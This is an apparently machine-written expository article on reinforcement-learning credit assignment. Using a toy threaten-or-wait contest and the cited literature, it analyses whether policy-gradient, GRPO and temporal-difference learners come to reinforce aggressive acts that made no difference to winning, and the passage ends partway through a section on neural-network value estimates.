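# Do learning agents credit aggression that merely came before a win?

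## What does it mean to credit an aggressive act for a win it did not cause?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Game-playing programs and some robots learn this way, and developers use the same methods to train language models. In many of these tasks, the reward comes only at the end, as a win or a loss, after the agent has taken many actions. Not all the actions that come before a win help to cause it.

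Here, an aggressive act is any act that attacks, threatens or removes a rival, whatever the motive. A program that shoots another player's character acts aggressively whether or not anything inside it resembles hostility. Aggression is non-causal if it left the chance of winning unchanged. If training makes such an act more frequent because a win followed it, the agent becomes more aggressive without getting better at winning.

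### A small contest and the terms it needs

Suppose a learning agent and a rival want the same prize. The agent makes a single decision, whether to threaten the rival or wait, and chooses each option with probability 0.5. The rival is weak in half of all contests and strong in the other half, and the agent cannot tell which kind it faces. Whether it threatens or waits, the agent wins with probability 0.9 against a weak rival and 0.3 against a strong one. The agent's reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

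*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the field's terms, which apply easily to this contest. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each act in each situation the agent can observe; here it amounts to a coin toss. The reward is the 1 or 0 at the end. The return is the total reward that follows a given moment. An agent that plays three contests in a row and wins the first and third has a return of 2, or 1.81 if it discounts each later contest by a further factor of 0.9.

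Value is the return that the agent can expect, either from a situation or from an act taken in it. Entering the contest has a value of 0.6. So does threatening, and so does waiting. The advantage of an act is its value minus the average value of what the policy would do in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of act a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of the situation itself. For the threat this comes to 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

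The advantages are nonzero in a variant, the costly contest, which differs only in that each threat reduces the agent's reward by 0.05. Threatening now has a value of 0.55, and waiting still has a value of 0.6. A policy that does each half the time averages 0.575, so the advantage of threatening is −0.025 and that of waiting is +0.025.

### The credit assignment problem

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the underlying difficulty in 1961. A program that wins at chess has made a vast number of decisions, and the win alone doesn't show which ones mattered. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) quotes Minsky's description of the problem as "distributing credit for success" among all the decisions in a complicated plan. Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions would get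 a millionth. He thought this works only where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that machines built on that assumption are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

Credit assignment means working out how much each earlier act contributed to a later reward. The problem has grown since 1961. In *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Griffiths point to language models, which may choose thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before a single right-or-wrong reward arrives. They also argue that the field still lacks a precise formal statement of the problem. The classic remedies give more credit to whatever the agent did shortly before the reward, which they describe as *post hoc, ergo propter hoc* (after it, therefore because of it).

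Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* that agents struggle to assign credit because they lack information, not because rewards are rare. Adding the same positive constant to every reward gives the agent feedback at every step, but the best policy stays the same and is no easier to find. They measure information by how much the choice of act changes the distribution of returns. In the contest, a threat doesn't change that distribution, so it would carry zero bits of information about the result even if the agent received a result every second.

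### When an act counts as a cause

An act contributed to a win if the chance of winning would have been lower without it. This idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reviews. For Lewis, a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. Where chance plays a part, he asks whether the effect would have been *much* less likely without the cause. Credit comes in degrees, so "much" is unnecessary here. A threat that raises the chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.61 has made a small contribution and deserves a little credit.

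The advantage is the standard quantity in reinforcement learning that comes closest to this comparison. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) treats it as the causal effect of an act on the return. The paper opens with a lottery in which two people pick their favourite numbers and one of them wins a million dollars. The winner's choice did lead to the prize, but it had no higher expected reward than the loser's. The paper then splits any return into the agent's expected return at the outset, the effect of its own acts (skill) and the effect of everything outside its control (luck). Suppose an agent has a 0.6 chance of winning a contest and makes a threat that doesn't change that chance. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a win breaks down as 1 = 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 and a loss as 0 = 0.6 + 0 − 0.6, so the threat gets zero credit in both cases.

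The lottery also shows a limit of the advantage. In hindsight, the winner's choice mattered a great deal because other numbers would have lost, but the advantage misses this because it averages over every possible draw. Li and colleagues object that it therefore cannot capture what would have happened in one particular episode. They test the point on a small decision problem in which the agent's first act selects one of two branches. On the upper branch, the last act determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the lower branch a fair coin determines it regardless of what the agent does.

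The last act on the lower branch corresponds to the irrelevant threat, and Li and colleagues hold that an act which is not a cause should receive zero credit. Of the methods they compared, only their own and the advantage gave this act zero credit. The advantage of the first act is also zero, whichever branch it selects, because both branches succeed half the time under random play. Yet choosing the upper branch lets the agent control the result. The advantage is still right to give a useless attack no credit, but this holds only for the true advantage, which an agent has to estimate from experience.

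Lewis's comparison has a well-known gap of its own. Two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds back. The dictator would have died even without the first shot, yet that shot was plainly the cause. Philosophers call such cases pre-emption, and Lewis dealt with them by tracing a chain of intermediate events from the shot to the death. An agent is in the same position if it drives off a rival that an ally was about to drive off. The simple comparison classes its attack as non-causal, even though the attack drove the rival away. That is tolerable for deciding what an agent should learn, since it would have lost nothing by holding back, but it would be wrong to say that the attack did nothing. The contest avoids this problem because it has no ally waiting to step in.

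### Three histories behind one record

A log of play might contain the entry "threatened, won". At least three different histories fit it.

In one case, the threat made the rival back down, and the rival would have been more likely to win if the agent had waited. Crediting the threat is correct here, and an agent that threatens more often afterwards has learned something true about its situation.

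A threat can also be irrelevant to the win, as in the basic contest. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives a close parallel from a friendly soccer game. Alice plays rather badly and makes mistakes, but her partner Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. A learner that reinforces whatever preceded a win will make all of Alice's acts more likely, including her mistakes. Alice could not have known beforehand how good Megan was, so a win seemed as likely as a loss, and the victory seems to reflect well on everything she did. But Megan's skill did not prompt Alice's mistakes; the two only occurred in the same game.

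The remaining history is more treacherous, because a hidden factor prompted the attack and also produced the win. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. The second variant of the contest, the sighted contest, contains one. The player now sees the rival's strength before acting, and threatens weak rivals 80% of the time and strong rivals 20% of the time. The chances of winning remain 0.9 and 0.3 whatever the player does. In a hundred contests one would expect these counts:

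| | Threats | Wins after a threat | Waits | Wins after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic contest | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Sighted contest, weak rivals | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Sighted contest, strong rivals | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| Sighted contest, all rivals | 50 | 39 | 50 | 21 |

The sighted player wins nine in ten contests against weak rivals and three in ten against strong ones, whether it threatens or waits. But because it mostly threatens weak rivals, it wins 78% of all the contests in which it threatens and only 42% of those in which it waits, which makes its threats look effective.

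Nobody could tell the three histories apart after a single contest. A long record helps identify the irrelevant threat, since in the basic contest the win rates after threatening and after waiting both settle at 60%, but it does not separate the other two. Suppose a player decides by coin toss and its threats frighten rivals, so that it wins 78% of the time after a threat and 42% after waiting. Its totals would exactly match those of the sighted player in the last row of the table. To tell these two players apart, one would need to know the strength of each rival or make the sighted player toss a coin too, which would remove the gap between its win rates.

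Lewis excluded backtracking from judgements about causes. Here, backtracking would mean reasoning that if the sighted player had not threatened, the rival would probably have been strong and the player would probably have lost. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the right comparison typically holds the past fixed up to the moment of the act. A rival that was weak before the threat would have been just as weak without it, so the chance of winning would still have been 0.9, not the 0.42 that backtracking gives.

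Arumugam and colleagues propose measuring how much information an act carries about the return, given the situation. This measure also depends on how the situation is described. When the description includes the rival's strength, the sighted player's threats carry no information about the return. When the strength is left out, each choice between threatening and waiting carries about 0.10 bits of information about the result, even though the choice has no effect on it. The player itself avoids this confusion as long as it keeps separate estimates for weak and strong rivals, but another agent that learned from its games without seeing the rivals' strength would not. Pignatelli and colleagues note more generally that ordinary action values express a statistical correlation between acts and outcomes. Causal influence would be a more reliable guide, but it is much harder to learn from experience.

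### Why useless aggression is a special case

The same arithmetic applies to acts other than threats. If an agent turned in a circle before each contest, turning would also have an advantage of zero. Unlike a habit of turning, though, a habit of threatening or attacking would harm others.

A reinforcement-learning agent pursues the reward its designers gave it, which in a competitive game usually depends on winning or scoring and not on harm to the rival. In the basic contest, an agent that threatens every rival can expect 60 wins in a hundred, and so can an agent that threatens none. Both policies are optimal and earn the same return and leaderboard score, although the first agent's hundred threats bring it no benefit. Pignatelli and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a problem in which only the first action affects the outcome. Any policy that gets that action right is optimal, whatever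 later actions it takes, even though those actions contribute nothing. An agent can therefore perform its task optimally while making any number of pointless attacks.

If each threat in the contest carries a penalty of 0.05, an agent that always threatens expects a reward of 0.55 per contest and one that never threatens expects 0.6, so the reward at least slightly favors not threatening. Many real attacks have similar downsides, such as spent ammunition, lost time or the risk of retaliation, and a designer can add a penalty where the environment has none. A designer can also reward the agent for every hit. An agent that then learns to hit has assigned credit correctly, and the fault lies in the reward.

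If an attack neither helps nor harms the attacker, maximising expected return favours neither using it nor avoiding it. Whether a few wins that happen to follow the attack are enough to make it a habit depends on how the agent learns from them.

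## Does policy-gradient learning reinforce aggression that made no difference?

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making some acts more probable and others less probable after each game. Averaged over all possible games, they do not push an agent towards an act that makes no difference. But an agent learns only from the games it has played, and a win in any one of them can reinforce a useless threat.

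Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the family of methods known as REINFORCE, on which most later versions build. After an act a in situation s, REINFORCE changes each adjustable number θ in the policy by

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ ln π(a | s)

In the contest, the agent needs only one such number, θ, its preference for threatening. The probability of a threat is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so the agent is equally likely to threaten or wait when θ is zero, and more likely to threaten when θ is positive. The step size α, also called the learning rate, controls how much the agent changes after each game. R is the return and b is the baseline, which may be zero. The last factor measures how strongly θ affects the log-probability of the chosen act, so the update applies to that act. It equals 1 − p after a threat and −p after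 a wait. The formula does not depend on whether the act caused the return.

The figures for the contest below are the author's own calculations, not published results.

### What one win does to the policy

Suppose the agent starts with a preference of zero, a step size of 1 and no baseline. If it threatens and wins, the preference rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of threatening rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If it waits and wins, that probability falls to 0.38 instead. A loss changes nothing, because the return is zero. An older learning rule, linear reward-inaction, follows the same pattern, and the survey page *REINFORCE Algorithms* lists it as a special case of Williams's family of algorithms.

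| What happened | Chance | Change in preference, no baseline | Change in preference, baseline 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened and won | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Threatened and lost | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Waited and won | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Waited and lost | 0.2 | 0 | +0.3 |

The changes in each column add up to zero when weighted by their chances. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general reason for softmax policies, which turn preferences into probabilities in this way. The expected change in an act's preference is proportional to the act's probability times its advantage. Threatening has an advantage of zero, so the expected change is zero however often the agent threatens. The same is true in the sighted contest if the agent keeps separate preferences for weak and strong rivals.

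The usual baseline is the value of the situation, here 0.6. With it, a win after a threat raises the preference by only 0.2 and the probability of threatening to 0.55, while a loss now counts against the threat. The baseline leaves the average push alone, since the agent subtracts the same amount whichever act it chose, but it reduces the noise. At p = 0.5 and step size 1, the variance of the change is

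0.25 × [0.24 + (0.6 − b)²]

which comes to 0.15 without a baseline and 0.06 with a baseline of 0.6. No other constant does better. The remaining 0.06 is there because a contest with a 0.6 chance of a win pays either 1 or 0, and never 0.6. (Baselines that use information from later in the game can remove some of this too, as a later section explains.)

### How chance turns a useless threat into a habit

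Although the average change is zero, the policy can drift away from where it started. Each change adds to the last, as in a random walk, and nothing in the basic contest pulls the preference back towards zero.

With the baseline, each change in the preference has a variance of 0.24 × p(1 − p) at step size 1. The variance is greatest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the policy moves much more slowly near the extremes. A typical game shifts the probability of threatening by about six percentage points at p = 0.5, but by only about a twentieth of a point at p = 0.99. An agent that threatens 99 times in 100 has few chances to learn that waiting wins just as often. Over a long run, the policy spends most of its time near one extreme or the other.

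At a step size of 1, the agent needs roughly 100 games on average to reach either 90% threatening or 90% waiting, or roughly 40 without the baseline, if the changes are treated as continuous noise. The two outcomes are equally likely. The average rate of threatening in a large group of such agents would therefore not rise, and a researcher who recorded only that average would not see that about half of the agents had become habitual threateners.

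Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, compare this kind of learning with evolution. Their equation has a selection term, proportional to the difference in average reward between two acts, and a noise term whose leading part resembles random genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread through a population by luck. When the two acts have the same average reward, the selection term is zero but the drift remains. A mutation-like term also pushes the policy away from the extremes. They derived the equation for natural policy gradient, a variant described below, so it matches plain REINFORCE only loosely.

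In the costly contest, learning does select somewhat against threats. Each threat lowers the payoff by 0.05, so when the agent threatens half the time (p = 0.5), the expected change in its preference is 0.25 × (0.55 − 0.60) = −0.0125 per game. The standard deviation of the change is about 0.245, almost twenty times as large. The total expected change grows in proportion to the number of games, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the two become equal after (0.245/0.0125)² games, or about 400, if the policy stays near p = 0.5. For an agent that already threatens 90% of the time, this takes over a thousand games, and at 99% it takes nearly 10,000.

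A smaller step size makes the mistake much less likely. In the contest where every threat loses the agent reward, more than a quarter of agents with a step size of 1 would reach 90% threatening before they reached 10%. With a step size of 0.1, only about one in 10,000 would. But agents with the smaller step size learn more slowly, and need about 2,400 games on average to get their threats down to 10%.

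*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) works out this trade-off in general, using the same continuous approximation. (A bandit is a problem with a single repeated decision, like the contest.) For two acts, a learning rate just below the difference in their average rewards keeps the total loss near its minimum. In the costly contest that difference is 0.05, which corresponds to a step size of 0.1 here because Lattimore's agent has a separate preference for each act. In the basic contest the difference is zero, so no learning rate meets the condition. Lattimore also cites a proof that policy gradient eventually settles on the best act at any learning rate, but the proof requires a single best act, so it applies to the costly contest only.

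The problem gets worse with many acts. Lattimore considers a case with two good acts that differ very little and a larger number of bad ones. As the agent learns to avoid the bad acts, its preferences for both good acts rise, but unevenly. Unless the learning rate is tiny, the policy "picks a winner" between them at random, and by the time the agent has stopped choosing the bad acts, it may nearly always choose the slightly worse of the two good ones.

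Adding a third option to the basic contest shows why a lead grows. Suppose the agent can also concede, which always loses, and that it currently threatens with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.2 and concedes with probability 0.3. Its average reward is 0.42, so threatening and waiting both have an advantage of 0.18. But the expected push on each act is its advantage times its probability, which gives 0.09 for threatening and 0.036 for waiting. The agent is right to prefer threatening to conceding, but it learns this mostly by threatening, because it already threatens most often. Lattimore doubts that three acts are enough to produce the lasting failure, and the accompanying simulations support that view. The danger is greater for an agent with many poor options, as most agents have early in training.

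### Baselines that lock in early luck

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found that baselines affect how an agent learns, not only how noisy its updates are. If the baseline is lower than nearly every reward, nearly every act becomes more probable once the agent takes it, whether the act was good or bad, so the agent repeats what it has just done. They call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, most acts become less probable once taken, and the agent keeps trying alternatives. To rule out variance as the explanation, they compared baselines set equally far above and below the one with the least variance. The two produce equally noisy updates, yet the policy with the lower baseline settled sooner, sometimes on the wrong act.

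In their simplest test, one act always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. With a baseline of −1, even the act that gives 0 counts as a success. They ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the trials ended on the act that gives 0, with the highest share at the largest step size.

These trials used natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. For a softmax policy, this means dividing the change by the probability of the chosen act. The preference then keeps moving when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, where ordinary policy gradient (REINFORCE) slows down. Chung and colleagues prove that an agent trained with natural policy gradient can keep choosing the worse act forever. They show that with ordinary policy gradient, the policy in this two-act problem converges in probability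 to the better act, although in their experiments it could stay near the worse act for a long time.

Chung and colleagues have another result, again only for natural policy gradient, for a choice among three acts with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates can fall below 0.7. Choosing the second-best act then makes the agent more likely to choose it again, and the agent may settle on it permanently. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this with certainty, even though the updates are noisier. They also tried natural policy gradient on a longer task, a grid of four rooms with two small prizes nearby and the largest in the furthest room. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no prize within the time limit.

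Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, again for natural policy gradient, that the usual value baseline avoids permanent failure. When an agent chooses one act almost every time, the value of its situation is almost equal to the value of that act, so the act gains little from further repetition. Without a baseline, the probability of all other acts can shrink exponentially, and the agent may never try another one. With the value baseline and suitable step sizes, that probability shrinks slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every act. Mei and colleagues say the baseline makes updates less "aggressive", meaning smaller. The variance can grow without limit with or without the baseline, so noise reduction cannot explain the benefit.

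Recovery may still be very slow. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on an action worth 0.95, although another was worth 0.97. The policy took about eight million updates to move away from the worse action. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the true value of its situation, which in practice it has to estimate.

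The lack of a baseline also matters in the basic contest. Without one, natural policy gradient would increase the preference for threatening after each win that followed a threat and leave it unchanged after each loss. A run of threats could make waiting so unlikely that the agent never waited again.

### What an entropy bonus changes

The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the available acts. Many developers reward entropy by adding it to the objective with a weight τ. In the contest, this term adds an expected push of −τθp(1 − p) to the preference θ, before multiplying by the step size, and so pulls the policy back towards equal probabilities.

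In the basic contest, an entropy bonus is enough to stop the habit from forming. With a step size of 0.1 and a bonus weight of 0.05, the agent would spend about 95% of its time with a probability of threatening between roughly a quarter and three quarters. But the bonus rewards variety and doesn't specifically penalise useless threats. In the costly contest, the best policy without the bonus never threatens. With the bonus, the best policy threatens with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.05/τ)), where τ is the bonus's weight. This probability is 27% at a weight of 0.05. A weight of 0.01 brings it below 1% but protects less against drift.

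Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that the bonus greatly speeds up convergence to this compromise policy when the agent can compute the exact gradient, which a real agent cannot. Chung and colleagues discuss the same compromise and propose another remedy. The agent draws its acts from a separate policy that tries everything often enough, and reweights the updates to correct for this. Natural policy gradient then converges in probability to the best act with any bounded baseline. For a designer worried about useless attacks, this means making the agent hold back in some games so that it can learn what happens when it doesn't attack.

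### One score for a whole attempt

Most games involve more than one decision, and the simplest form of REINFORCE multiplies the push on every act in an episode by the same return. Suppose a game contains 20 decisions to threaten or wait, none of which affects the result, and the agent wins 60% of the time. If it threatens in 14 of them and wins, the preference for threatening rises by 0.4 × (14 − 10) = 1.6 at a step size of 1, even with the baseline. The probability of threatening rises from 0.50 to 0.83. The average push is still zero, but its variance is 1.2, compared with 0.06 for a single decision. The next section covers the problems with methods that give more credit to recent acts.

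In longer games, an otherwise useless attack can also raise an agent's chance of winning, because the agent's later acts may depend on its earlier ones. A language model's nearly always do, because it reads what it has already written. If a model plans more carefully after opening with a threat, the threat raises its chance of winning under its present policy. Policy-gradient learning will then reinforce the threat on average, even though a better policy would plan carefully without it.

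Whole-episode credit is now standard in training language models to reason. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) set out in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, the advantage of an attempt is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token in the attempt receives this same number. A pointless step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

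Suppose a model plays the basic contest 16 times and wins 10. Each win gets an advantage of +0.77 and each loss −1.29. If the model threatened in six of the wins and two of the losses, the advantages add up to about +2.1 for threatening and −2.1 for waiting, although the difference is due to chance. In another group, waiting may have the higher total. Using the group mean as a baseline does not separate acts that affected the outcome from acts that didn't.

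Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) works this out for groups of 16. When half the attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1. When only one succeeds, it gets √15, or about 3.87. The usual safeguard, clipping, limits how far an update can change a token's probability but does not cap the advantage itself, and so it removes little of this extra weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* also splits the chance of success into a part that comes from sound reasoning and a part that does not:

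p(success) = p(reasoning) + (1 − p(reasoning)) × p(lucky)

A model that can work out 10% of its problems and guesses among four options on the rest would succeed 32.5% of the time, and more than two thirds of its successes would be guesses. Training credits every step of those successful guesses as if it had helped. Similarly, a single win against a much stronger rival would give any threat that came before it nearly four times the usual credit.

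### When training narrows the policy

This drift matters in practice to developers of language models, because policies often lose entropy during training and stop exploring. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss to the relation between an act's advantage and its probability. Rewarding an already common act concentrates the policy further, while rewarding a rare one spreads it out. In their experiments, runs that kept more entropy during training tended to end with higher test accuracy. They propose holding entropy near a target by either modifying the advantages or adapting the clipping limits. When an agent with a useless habit loses entropy, it stops trying the alternative that would show the habit makes no difference.

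Chen and colleagues in effect ran an extreme version of the basic contest. They trained language models with GRPO on mathematics problems but decided each reward by a coin toss, so nothing a model wrote affected its reward. The policies still changed, and the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. On a harder set of problems, the same model's accuracy fluctuated like a random walk, with little improvement.

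Accuracy improved in some other runs. One 8-billion-parameter model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on a standard test within 100 steps of unclipped training, before training became unstable and performance collapsed. Researchers disagree about why random rewards can help, and some have found that they do not help consistently. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more likely to benefit because more of their randomly rewarded answers are correct.

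Their theory also covers learning without clipping when there are two possible acts. Random rewards reduce entropy on average when the more common act has a probability below about 0.82, and increase it above that. The calculation for the basic contest gives the same threshold. So an agent that starts out equally likely to choose either act will, on average, come to favor one of them, though nobody can predict whether it will favor threats.

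The errors described so far have no preferred direction, but *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) describes a common practice that gives them one. Developers often sample from a sharpened version of a model's policy, either by excluding improbable tokens or by lowering the "temperature", which makes probable tokens even more probable. They then train the model as if it had followed the original policy. Adding a constant to every advantage is harmless when the model follows its policy exactly. Under sharpened sampling, a positive constant concentrates the policy and a negative one spreads it out.

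In the basic contest, suppose the policy gives threatening a probability of 0.60, but the agent plays at a temperature of 0.5, which raises the actual rate to 0.69. Without a baseline, the expected push towards threatening is 0.6 × (0.69 − 0.60), or about 0.055 per game at a step size of 1. That is more than four times the push against threatening in the costly contest at p = 0.5, and it grows with more games. If the agent had begun with a slight preference for waiting, the same error would have favoured waiting. The value baseline removes this push in this case, because the average reward minus the baseline is zero.

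In GRPO the advantages within each group add up to zero, but such a constant still arises because long attempts contain more tokens and often carry more weight. Wang and colleagues found that developers can reverse its sign by changing how they treat attempts that run over the length limit. If these count as failures, the constant is negative and entropy rises; if developers leave them out of the update, it is positive and entropy falls. In a 9-billion-parameter model trained with sharpened sampling, cancelling the constant raised accuracy on unseen problems by 8.2 percentage points after ten steps, compared with the uncorrected method. Making the training calculation match the way the model had sampled its tokens raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Neither correction made a difference when the model had followed its policy exactly.

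## When does temporal-difference learning overvalue aggression that made no difference?

Temporal-difference learning works through estimates of value. The agent predicts how much reward will follow, sees what happens next and corrects the prediction. It will favour a useless threat if its estimate for threatening is too high, or if its estimate for waiting is too low. Errors that come from a few lucky games usually fade with experience. They last longer when the agent stops trying the alternative, when it keeps correcting its estimates in large steps, or when a neural network treats different attacks alike. A more stubborn error arises when the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, lacks information that influenced the decision to attack. (The figures for the contest are again calculations, not published results.)

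### How a win reaches an earlier threat

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, give the temporal-difference (TD) error in its usual form:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the estimated value of the situation the agent has left, V(s′) is the estimate for the new situation, and γ is the discount. The critic adjusts V(s) by this error times the step size α. Actor-critic methods train a policy and a critic together, and they use the same error in place of the return when updating the policy.

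Q-learning estimates the value of each act in each situation. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, write its update as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the acts a′ available in the new situation. The contest ends after one decision, so the bracket is just the result minus the old estimate. With a step size of 0.1, a first win after a threat raises its estimate from 0 to 0.1, a second win raises it to 0.19, and a loss would then take away a tenth of that.

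Both rules correct only the latest estimate. TD(λ) also corrects earlier ones, using an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent situations or acts. An entry goes up by 1 when the agent visits the situation or takes the act, and all entries shrink by a factor of γλ at each step. Every estimate then changes by α times the error times its trace. As Gözel (2026) sets out in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, an error that occurs j steps later has a weight of (γλ)^j. With a discount of 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a threat five steps before a win receives 0.891⁵, or about 56%, of the error. With λ = 0 it would receive none, and with λ = 1 it would receive 95%. (Synapses may keep a similar trace, as a later section explains.)

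A threat's share of the error depends only on its timing, so a useless threat gets as much credit for a win as a decisive one made at the same moment. But the same trace also passes back errors from losses. If the critic's estimate is 0.6 just before the end, a win gives an error of +0.4 and a loss gives −0.6. The threat receives +0.22 after a win and −0.34 after a loss. Since the agent wins 60% of the time, these cancel on average.

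Temporal-difference learning gives no credit for a win that the critic fully predicted, because the prediction error is zero. If a rival has already collapsed when the agent lands a last, needless blow, a well-trained critic values the position near 1, so the win produces almost no error. The large error came earlier, when the rival collapsed, and the acts before the collapse got the credit. At the start of training, however, every estimate is 0, so the same win produces an error of 1 and the needless blow gets the largest share of the credit.

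With a good critic, the credit a threat receives depends less on luck than it does in policy-gradient learning. If the position after a threat is worth as much as the position after waiting, the one-step error for the threat averages zero and doesn't depend on anything that happens later in the game. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that this error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage if the critic's values are exact. Those values seldom are exact, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes actor-critic methods as accepting bias whenever the critic is wrong in exchange for less noisy updates.

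### An agent that never tries waiting

A greedy agent always chooses the act with the higher estimate, and tosses a coin if they are equal. Suppose both estimates start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. In the basic contest, losses leave both estimates at 0, so the agent keeps tossing coins until its first win. That win raises the estimate of the act that came before it to 0.1, and the agent chooses that act from then on. For half of all such agents, the act is threatening. Later losses shrink its estimate but never to 0, and the other act's estimate stays at 0 because the agent no longer tries it.

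If every threat carries a penalty of 0.05, luck still decides which action an agent settles on. An agent whose first threat loses has an estimate of −0.005 for threatening and waits from then on. This shifts the odds slightly towards waiting, but 37.5% of agents still get their first win from a threat. Their estimate for threatening then settles around 0.55, which is correct, but their estimate for waiting stays at 0 when the true value is 0.6. They are not quite certain to keep threatening for ever. Eleven losses in a row straight after the first win would make an agent try waiting, but the chance of that is about 1 in 24,000. Once the estimate for threatening has settled, it would take about 24 losses in a row, with a chance of roughly 3 in 10 billion.

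Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when greedy learning fails in this way. Their learner knows in advance which sets of rewards are possible, and picks the one that best fits its experience. It can get stuck if there is a "decoy", a possible set of rewards that gives a worse act its true value but makes that act the best one. In the costly contest, "threatening is worth 0.55 and waiting 0.50" is a decoy, since no number of threats could contradict it. An agent that knew the two values add up to 1.15 would escape, because it could work out the value of waiting from the value of threatening. Slivkins and colleagues prove that without such knowledge there is always some chance of permanent failure, though it may be very small.

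Trying each act several times before turning greedy helps, but the agent can still drop the better act for good. An exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is to prove that the chance of this is at least of the order of the difference between the two acts' values. The agent can avoid this by continuing to explore. If it acts at random in 10% of games, it waits in at least 5% of all games, and after about 400 games its estimate for waiting has moved most of the way to 0.6.

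### Estimates that never settle

Exploration reveals a disadvantage of 0.05 only if the estimates are steady enough. With a constant step size α, each new result shifts the estimate, however many games came before. The estimate's variance settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of the result. In the contest, the result has a variance of 0.24, so a step size of 0.1 gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.11. Even after a million games, the agent's estimate of a threat's value is therefore only about as precise as a plain average of 19 games.

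The table shows what this does to an agent that tries both acts equally often in the costly contest.

| Step size | Typical error in each estimate | How often threatening looks better than waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | under 0.1% |

Zhang and Xie prove the general result for Q-learning, assuming that the agent keeps trying every act in every situation. With a constant step size, the distribution of the estimates approaches a stable one exponentially fast, but the estimates themselves keep varying. More data removes this variation only if the step size shrinks or the estimates are averaged over time. If the step size after the nth trial of an act is 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of all its results, and about 770 trials of each act are enough to make the penalty of 0.05 twice its standard error. Averaging the estimates while keeping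 the step size constant also removes the variance, but leaves a small bias.

That bias is larger when two acts are equally good, as they are when a threat is free and useless. *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bias is then proportional to the square root of the step size, provided the agent can reach the tied situation from another one. This happens because the Q-learning update uses the maximum of the agent's estimates. Suppose the agent can choose to enter the contest from some earlier position. Its estimates for threatening and waiting each scatter around 0.6, and the update takes whichever is higher at the time. At a step size of 0.1, the higher one averages about 0.66. The agent therefore overvalues the contest only because it offers a second option that makes no difference,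 and might seek out fights for that reason.

Zhang and colleagues propose running two learners, one with twice the step size of the other, and combining their averages so that the main part of the bias cancels. In the contest, this would change the excess from 0.063 to about −0.006.

### Value that spreads between attacks

A table can store a separate value estimate for every attack in every situation, but a neural network uses the same internal features for many situations, so correcting its estimate in one changes its estimates in others.

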